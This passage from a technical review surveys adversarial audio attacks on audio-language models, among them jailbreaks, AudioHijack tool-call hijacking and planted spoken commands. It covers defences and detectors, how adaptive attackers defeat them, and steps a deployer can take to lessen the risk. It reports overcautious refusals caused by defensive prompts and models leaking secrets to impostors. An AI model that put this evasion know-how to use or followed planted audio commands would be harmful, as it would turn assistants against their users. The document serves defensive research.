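The defence changes the few per cent of neurons with the highest values. Activation patching replaces their values with those from the clean recording, pruning sets them to zero, and bias addition adds a constant. The team tested each method in the audio encoder and in the language model. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2-Audio.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Usefulness of ordinary answers (1–10) | Word error rate |
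|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| Denoising program alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.9% |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.2% |
| Patching 20% of language-model neurons | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.7% |
| Adding a bias to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 100% | 5.97 | 85.9% |

The last row shows a problem with how the team counted successes. The judge searched for set phrases and treated nonsense as safe, so every attack counted as stopped even though adding the bias had ruined the model's ability to transcribe speech.

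The figures for patching have a different problem. The table combines results from two versions of the defence. To measure how many attacks patching stopped, the researchers took activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender would not have. To measure usefulness, they took activations from a denoised version of the input, as a defender would have to do. Since denoising alone stopped 99.2% of these attacks, patching has almost no room to improve on it in safety. Its potential advantage is that it does less damage to ordinary answers, but it requires three times as much computation to run the model, as well as the denoising.

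The success of encoder patching is weak evidence about where the attack acts, since everything the language model receives from the sound passes through the encoder. Patching the language model is more informative. Restoring clean values in 5% of its neurons stopped 96% of attacks, while setting the same share to zero stopped only 60%, so disruption alone does not explain the whole effect. The perturbation evidently works through language-model activations that a defender can still correct. But the method picks the neurons that changed most, across many layers, so it does not identify a specific layer or mechanism.

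Setting 1% of the encoder's neurons to zero stopped 99.6% of attacks, even though it did not restore the original activations. The attack appears to depend on a precise pattern of encoder activity and to fail when an important part is missing. That would be true whether the pattern carried hidden speech, forced the opening of the answer or pushed the model across a refusal boundary. Restoring only the refusal coordinate, while leaving the other activations as the attack had set them, would better test the last explanation.

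Other methods try to strengthen refusal directly. Lin and colleagues report that steering methods designed for text models fail on audio because sound produces such different activations. Their method, SARSteer, derives its steering direction from how the activations for a harmful prompt change when a refusal is added. Liao and colleagues use the risk signal from their probes to decide when to intervene, which should spare harmless requests. An attacker who knows about such a probe could try to keep its signal low, so it should be tested as carefully as any other detector.

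### Warnings and guard models

Another defence is to place reminders to behave responsibly before and after the user's request. When Jin and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-Audio, AdvWave's success rate fell from 86.4% to 27.5%, but the word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 6.9% to 33.1%. They suspect that the model had started refusing to transcribe harmless recordings.

Warning the model did little against AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues gave Voxtral-Mini a prompt that explained the threat and included examples of clean and hijacked conversations. The attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. The exceptions were refusing ordinary requests and passing on phishing links. A safety reminder may help more against jailbreaks, because the request itself is harmful. Such a reminder gives a model little reason to avoid a harmless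 planted answer, such as a claim to hear nothing.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (May 2026) is the broadest comparison of prompts and guard models. Feng and colleagues put 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests to ten open models. They tested a defensive system prompt and VoiceShield, a classifier that screens the audio before the model answers. Three of the attacks changed the wording. Two others tried up to 20 random variations of the voice or the signal, and counted as successful if any variation worked. None of the attacks used gradients.

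| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Spoken jailbreak instructions | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request framed as a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless content | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 20 changes of voice or delivery | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Up to 20 changes to the signal | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
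| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped the most explicit attack almost completely but barely affected the search over voices. The prompt worked better than VoiceShield against four of the five attacks, but it made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. Everyday users would probably see fewer refusals, because the harmless requests in JailbreakBench cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. Averaged over the five attacks, the success rate fell from 28% to 19% with VoiceShield and to 8% with the prompt. The paper's own averages are lower because they also include requests without an attack.

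Response time is a poor measure of which defence is better. VoiceShield added 0.14 seconds per request, but it cut the average time for requests that all ten models rejected from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because blocked requests never reach the model. For requests that all ten answered, the average rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds. The prompt appeared to cut that average to 4.5 seconds, but all ten models answered only two requests with it, compared with 23 without a defence. Much of the apparent gain in speed therefore comes from refusing more requests or answering more briefly.

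### Detecting an attack

A detector tries to flag attacks without changing the input or the model. Chen and colleagues tested several on AudioHijack. The simplest prompted the model to check its answer against the user's original request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean cases. It caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse or answer that it heard nothing, since those answers look like ordinary failures. It did better when the planted answer was openly malicious.

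Another detector hides part of the audio from the model and measures how much its predictions change. If P is the model's prediction for the next token with the full audio and Q its prediction with part of it masked, the score is

D = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The idea is that an attack depends on details that masking would destroy. The AUC, the chance that a random attack is ranked as more suspicious than a random clean recording, was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much of the audio the detector masked. A threshold that made the two kinds of error equally common would miss 21% to 36% of attacks and flag the same share of clean recordings.

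The team also compared predictions before and after distorting the whole recording, for example by filtering or resampling it. The AUC stayed below 0.6, while random guessing would give 0.5. Chen and colleagues think the attack largely survived these distortions. Filters that work against AdvWave may therefore do little against AudioHijack.

The best detector, by Chen and colleagues, used the model's attention, which the attack shifts away from the user's request and towards the recording. They measured the difference between attention to the recording and attention to the request for every attention head in every layer. They then reduced these differences to a few dimensions and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier caught 93% of attacks (its recall), and 98% of the inputs it flagged were attacks (its precision). Recall fell to 69% against an adaptive attacker.

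This detector suits attacks that compete with a separate request from the user. In a jailbreak, the recording is often the request itself, so heavy attention to it would be normal. The experiment does not show that the classifier would recognize perturbed harmful questions.

### Attackers who expect the defence

If D is the processing that a defence applies, an attacker with white-box access to the whole system faces the same kind of problem as before:

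minimize L( F( D(x + δ) ), y ) over δ, within the budget

Testing a defence with perturbations computed without it shows only whether those perturbations still work, not whether others would. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to search for others that do. Two of the studies report how much this changes attack success.

| Defence and model | No defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
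|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, one of Peri and colleagues' models | 90.9% | 2.5% | 68.2% |
| ALMGuard, LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% | 2.9% | about 66% |

The last figure assumes that the 11.9% reduction Jin and colleagues report is in percentage points. If it is relative, the rate is about 69%. Either way, ALMGuard lost most of its apparent benefit. It still did better than the other five defences they tested, each of which let through more than 70% of adaptive attacks. The attack succeeded more often with smoothing than with no defence. Jin and colleagues suggest that computing the attack with smoothing in place made the attack more robust, much as varied training data can improve a model.

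Even these figures may overstate how well the defences work. Peri and colleagues limited the attacker to 100 steps and note that a longer search could succeed more often. Jin and colleagues report the adaptive test only for LLaMA-Omni, which refuses little even without an attack.

The noise defence did force the attacker to use much louder perturbations. Their average SNR fell from 60 to 10 dB, which corresponds to about 300 times the amplitude. The researchers did not look for the quietest perturbation that would work, so the increase needed may be smaller. Loudness would not matter to someone jailbreaking a model for their own use, but it could matter a great deal to someone hiding an attack in another person's recording.

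The original perturbations put the model in states where faint noise restored the refusal, whereas the adaptive ones put it in states where it complied despite much stronger noise. If there is a misaligned region, the original, quieter attacks may have stopped near its edge, while the louder adaptive attacks went further in.

Chen and colleagues' attention classifier is the only other defence here that was tested against an adaptive attack. They report no such test for the masking test, self-review or the warning prompt, and Feng and colleagues tested no adaptive white-box attacks. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that a defence that withstands an attacker with full access to the model need not be tested against weaker attackers, but their attacker had full access only to the undefended model. Patching may hold up better than noise did, but its 99% result is not yet evidence of that.

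A mathematical guarantee does not fill this gap. Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − α, the average loss on future jailbreaks exceeds the average loss on the n training examples by at most

√( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

ALMGuard uses 50 requests and three attacks, which give 150 examples. For that many examples, the proof bounds the gap between the average loss on them and the expected loss on future attacks at 0.11, with 95% confidence and loss measured from 0 to 1. However, the proof requires the protective perturbation to be fixed before anyone sees the examples, and ALMGuard computes it from them. The proof also assumes that future attacks are random draws from the same source as the examples, whereas an adaptive attacker deliberately chooses an attack unlike those the defence has already stopped.

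### How many alarms would be real

Even a detector that attackers know nothing about can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Let p be the share of clips that contain an attack, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the share of clean clips that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

r·p / ( r·p + f·(1 − p) )

If one clip in 100,000 contains an attack, ten million clips would contain 100 attacks. A detector with a recall of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch 93 of them but also flag about 100,000 clean clips, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

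The precision of 0.98 that Chen and colleagues report is consistent with this, because attacks were far more common in their test than they would be in ordinary use. If half of their test recordings were attacks, their figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.9%. At that rate, about one alarm in 2,000 would be real in the example above. For self-review, which has a recall of 0.28 and a false-alarm rate of 4%, about one alarm in 14,000 would be real.

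For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about one clean clip in 108,000. Even with no false alarms, researchers would need to test more than 320,000 clean clips to be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was that low.

The share of alarms that are correct depends as much on the assumed attack rate as on the detector. If one clip in 100 contained an attack, as might happen with uploads from accounts already under suspicion, nearly half of the alarms from the same detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would be correct.

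## The threat to deployed audio systems: what the cases share and where they differ

Attack frequency depends on who can get sound into a product and what they would gain. The experiments cover only some combinations of attacker, model and product.

### Five attacks side by side

| | SALMONN perturbations, Gupta and colleagues | AdvWave-P, audited by Chen and colleagues | WhisperInject | Encoder attack, Ziv and colleagues | AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues |
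|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the sound | The user | The user | The user, or someone targeting the user | Anyone able to alter the speech | A third party |
| What the attacker must hold | All parameters | All parameters | All parameters | The encoder's parameters | All parameters of the model or a close relative |
| Model | SALMONN-7B | Qwen2-Audio | Five open models | Qwen2-Audio | 13 open and 3 commercial models |
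| Perturbation budget | ε of 0.0001 to 0.1, or no limit | ε of 0.01 | ε of 0.2 | ε of 0.02 | No fixed ε; SNR of about 29 to 30 dB |
| Goal | Toxic answers to many requests | A harmful answer to the spoken request | A harmful answer chosen in advance | A chosen transcript | A chosen misbehaviour |
| Judge | Mixtral, with checks by hand | GPT-4o-mini | StrongREJECT, LlamaGuard and JailbreakEval | Exact match | Three language models; completed calls for tools |
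| Transfer | Not tested | None to or from LLaMA-Omni | Suggested, without figures | Not tested | Partial, to related commercial models |
| Playback through the air | Weaker when re-recorded in a quiet room | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

In all five cases, the attacker had at least the audio encoder's parameters. The models were also fairly small; the largest of the 13 open models in the AudioHijack study has nine billion parameters. None of the five teams computed a perturbation on a leading closed model.

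For a deployer, the biggest difference is who is harmed. A user who jailbreaks a model wants its answer, while AudioHijack works against the user. Gupta and colleagues describe a case in between, where the user is the attacker but the deployer is harmed. In their hypothetical example, a caller to a bank's voice-only hotline plays a perturbed recording that gets the assistant to make discriminatory remarks about who deserves a loan, and the bank may be liable for them.

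### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Which of two models looks more vulnerable to an attack can depend on whether the success rate covers all harmful requests or only those the model refused without the attack. Suppose model A answers 40 of 100 harmful requests without any attack, and model B answers none. A perturbation then gets A to answer 30 of the 60 requests it had refused, and B to answer 60 of its 100. Over all requests, the success rate is 70% for A, including the 40 requests it answered without the attack, and 60% for B. Over only the requests each model first refused, the rate is 50% for A and 60% for B.

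The published studies differ in which requests or recordings they included. Gupta and colleagues tested only requests that SALMONN had refused, while the AdvWave-P audit counted all 520 requests. The AudioHijack team tested commercial systems only with recordings that had already worked on a local model.

Success rates also depend on the number of tries. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. One of their attacks rewords each request persuasively in 40 ways and counts as successful if any version works. It succeeded on 45 of the 50 spoken requests to GPT-4o-Audio, or 90%. That could mean as few as 45 successes in 2,000 attempts, a rate of 2.25% per attempt. The true rate per attempt was probably higher, but it can't be worked out from the 90% figure. By contrast, the AdvWave-P audit's main result is based on one answer per request.

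An attack's name may not show whether it used gradients. In *JALMBench*, Peng and colleagues report that AdvWave succeeded on 98% of requests to Qwen2-Audio, ten points more than its developers had reported. But Peng and colleagues used a version that needs no gradients, because it had done better in their tests than the gradient-based version.

The studies also use different judges, and changing the judge can change which model looks weakest. In the audit of AdvWave-P, Chen and colleagues used different judges for different experiments and chose not to pool the results. They also note that the provider offers no fixed version of their main judge, so repeating the scoring later may give different labels. Comparisons within a study, such as perturbed against clean recordings under one judge, are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

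### A product built on open weights

If a product is built on an open model, an attacker can download the model and compute a perturbation on it. The experiments support this threat better than any other. AudioHijack recordings also worked in more than half of trials for every kind of misbehaviour on hosted versions of two open models. Chen and colleagues did not know how the hosted services formatted their tool instructions, so an attacker evidently does not need an exact copy of a product's setup.

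Simple changes to the settings offer little protection. The AudioHijack team raised Voxtral-Mini's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, from the default of 0.7 to 1.3, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Its success rate fell faster for tool misuse than for other misbehaviour. Shorter recordings gave the attacker less audio to alter, but the attack still worked at least 63% of the time with 7.5-second recordings.

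Many companies fine-tune an open model before using it. A perturbation would probably survive light fine-tuning to some extent, since some AudioHijack recordings worked on an audio model built on an entirely different language model. This is an inference, because the team tested released models, not customized copies.

Nobody has tested the imagined bank hotline either. A traditional telephone line carries little above about 3.4 kHz, and AdvWave-P lost most of its effect when researchers removed any one frequency band. A perturbation computed without accounting for the line's filtering would therefore probably fail. But searches limited to about half the frequencies from the start often succeeded, so the line is not a dependable defence. To measure its exposure, a bank would have to test recordings computed with that filtering taken into account.

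### A closed model that shares an open encoder

The only direct evidence for this threat is that AudioHijack recordings partly transferred to Voxtral Small, but the team computed them using an entire related model. Ziv and colleagues used only the encoder, but they did not attack a private model or test harmful requests.

An encoder-only attack also has a limited choice of targets. It can make the sound's features resemble those of a typed instruction, but the AudioHijack team rejected this approach because sound and text occupy different parts of the model's input space, which often makes the attack unstable or ineffective. Ziv and colleagues imitated a spoken phrase. This suits a harmless-looking command better than a harmful request that the model would refuse even if it were spoken.

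Further training changes how a copy of a public encoder responds to small perturbations, so an attack built on the original may not transfer to a model that uses the copy. Attacks in *GRM* also transferred weakly between models with Whisper encoders, which is another reason to doubt that a shared encoder is enough for transfer.

The missing experiment would test an encoder-only perturbation on another developer's private model. An outsider would need that model's responses to many test recordings, but its developer could easily run the experiment using the public encoder and its own system.

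### A fully closed model

When every component is private, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers. In *AudioJailbreak*, perturbations from eight open models never made GPT-4o-Audio answer a harmful request. Chen and colleagues likewise describe transfer between model families as insufficient. These failures are encouraging, but they do not measure how a closed model would respond to a perturbation computed on its own parameters. A leak or an insider could make such an attack possible.

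Closed models are much weaker against spoken attacks that need no gradients. *VoxSafeBench*, first released in April 2026, covers GPT-4o-Audio and two Gemini 3 models. The table gives the share of spoken English requests that each model refused or safely redirected.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Single-message jailbreaks | Jailbreaks over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 97.0% | 20.2% | 9.2% |
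| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.2% | 47.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.1% | 29.4% | 10.0% |

The gap between the columns is wide enough to show that a high refusal rate for plain requests is a poor guide to how a model handles a determined user, even though an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless. *JALMBench* supports this with older models. GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to none of the 50 plain spoken requests, but at least one persuasive version worked for 90% of the requests on GPT-4o-Audio and 100% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

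Gemini 3 Pro often flagged attacks as unsafe that it had failed to refuse. When asked whether the content of single-message jailbreaks was unsafe, it labeled 80% of the spoken English ones unsafe. A separate check before the model answers might therefore stop more attacks. But the test included only unsafe items, so it did not measure how often such a check would block harmless requests.

*VoxSafeBench* also includes a test with a second voice. When an unsafe request played underneath a harmless one, the three closed models responded unsafely in about 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the model and language. In most of those cases, the model had handled the hidden request safely when it was played alone. By contrast, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro followed planted spoken instructions 69% of the time in tests by Liu and colleagues. The two tests used different sounds and different kinds of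 instructions. *VoxSafeBench* hid harmful requests, which models learn to refuse, while Liu and colleagues planted instructions for an agent to carry out.

These figures are already dated. OpenAI deprecated GPT-4o-Audio before the *VoxSafeBench* follow-up tests were finished, and newer Gemini models have since appeared. None of the benchmark's attacks used gradients, and outsiders cannot compute gradients on a private model, so only the developer can directly measure its robustness to gradient-based attacks. The natural place to publish the results is the system card, where developers report a model's safety tests. To be useful, the results would need to state the perturbation budget, the number of tries and the judge, and cover planted commands as well as harmful requests.

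### A pipeline that transcribes first

If the language model receives only a transcript, a perturbation can affect it only by changing the words. With the quiet perturbations that jailbroke SALMONN but left Whisper's transcripts correct, a text model would receive only an ordinary question about mountains. A product that sends the audio to the model lacks this protection, even if it also makes a transcript for its records or filter.

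Speech recognizers are also vulnerable. Carlini and Wagner made one transcribe audio as any phrase they chose, and *Muting Whisper* describes a sound that makes Whisper transcribe nothing. An attacker could therefore plant a false command or erase part of a meeting from its transcript. A hidden harmful request would be less useful to the attacker, because it would reach the text model as plain words and face its normal refusals and filters. These are inferences from separate experiments, since none of the five studies in the comparison tested a current recognizer, a current text model and working tools together.

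A transcript also does not protect against jailbreaks that depend on wording. Across four such attacks and the models that Peng and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 49.7% for text and 37.5% for speech. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, all four attacks succeeded more often through speech. In *VoxSafeBench*, the Gemini 3 models refused more single-message English jailbreaks when they were spoken than when they were written. Switching to a pipeline could therefore make a product more or less resistant to these attacks, depending on the models involved.

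The pipeline also discards information that could make answers safer, such as whether the speaker is a child. End-to-end models currently make limited use of this information. When a request for help with something suitable only for adults came in a child's voice, Gemini 3 Pro took the speaker's age into account 39.5% of the time. Text models given the same words and a note that the speaker was a child did so up to 92.5% of the time. A pipeline that detected the speaker's age and added it to the transcript might lose little, if the detection was reliable.

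### When gradients are worth the trouble

A user who wants forbidden answers and has a model's parameters does not need an audio perturbation, because fine-tuning on harmless data or editing the model's activations can remove most of its refusals. A user without the parameters cannot compute its gradients, but can try rewording, role play or repeated changes of voice.

Those methods are also fast. Feng and colleagues measured the time per harmful request across ten open models, including preparing the audio, running the model and judging the answer. Presenting the request as a story, their most successful wording-based attack, took 11.9 seconds. Searching through 20 voices and styles worked more often but took 75 seconds. By comparison, the AudioHijack team needed 32 minutes on two graphics cards to perturb 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, and 107 minutes when the clip lasted ten minutes.

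Thirty-two minutes is about 160 times as long as 11.9 seconds, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the tasks and hardware differ. That much extra computing time is hard to justify for a single answer, but if the same recording reaches 1,000 people, the computing time falls to about two seconds per person. Gradients are therefore more attractive when an attacker can reuse the result.

An attacker may not need a perturbation to make a reusable recording either. *Acoustic Interference* (2026) describes a set of harmless-sounding recordings that weaken refusals when a user plays them alongside ordinary typed requests. The same recordings work for many requests without new optimization for each one, and the researchers tested them on ten models. They attribute the effect to qualities of the sound other than its content. If they are right, the recordings don't need a hidden signal. But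 the attacker still types the harmful request, so a text filter can check it, and the method mainly serves users who want answers for themselves.

A perturbation is more useful to an attacker who cannot type the request and does not know what it will be. AudioHijack recordings worked on requests the attacker had never seen, and could make a model write an exact link or tool call. Plain spoken instructions can also hijack some agents, as Liu and colleagues showed, but only if the model follows instructions in the audio. AudioHijack also worked on models that do not support spoken instructions.

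Gradients are therefore most useful to attackers who target other people's assistants, especially assistants that run on models with public parameters and process widely shared recordings. Researchers have studied this threat less than jailbreaks by users. Chen and colleagues found only one earlier study of it in audio language models. That study demonstrated a few cases on two models, using perturbations that people could hear. How likely an attack is to succeed against a complete product remains unknown.

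### Questions for a deployer

For example, the operator of a meeting assistant that writes summaries and can send email should first establish which components are public. The product's name may not reveal this, so the operator may need to ask the supplier which encoder and language model the product contains, and whether anyone has trained them further. If the whole model is public, the operator should assume that attackers can test recordings privately until one works.

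In a meeting, every participant can insert sound into the model's input, and so can anyone whose video or music a participant plays. If an assistant fetches media from the web, strangers can too. The operator should have the surrounding software decide who may give commands, rather than rely on the model to tell these people apart. In *VoxSafeBench*, Gemini 3 Pro revealed a secret to an impostor about 36% of the time in English, even though it was the best of the tested models at this task. GPT-4o-Audio detected background speech in 57.5% of cases when asked, but took it into account in only 8.3% of its answers to sensitive questions.

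The operator also needs a list of what the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes summaries does not need permission to send email, and removing that permission rules out the worst outcome whatever audio the model receives. Tools that fetch text are also a risk, because a planted command could make the assistant open a page containing further instructions. Models in *VoxSafeBench* refused unsafe instructions far less often when the instructions came from a tool's output than when they came from the user.

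Of the remaining actions, the obvious candidates for user confirmation are sending data outside the company, spending money, deleting records and unlocking doors. The application should build the confirmation message from the tool call itself, showing the real recipient and attachments, because a hijacked model could describe the action misleadingly. The user should approve with a tap or a click, since a recording that can insert a command might also insert a "yes". Confirmation cannot catch false statements or phishing links, so the application should also let users check important claims against the original audio and treat links from a recording as untrusted.
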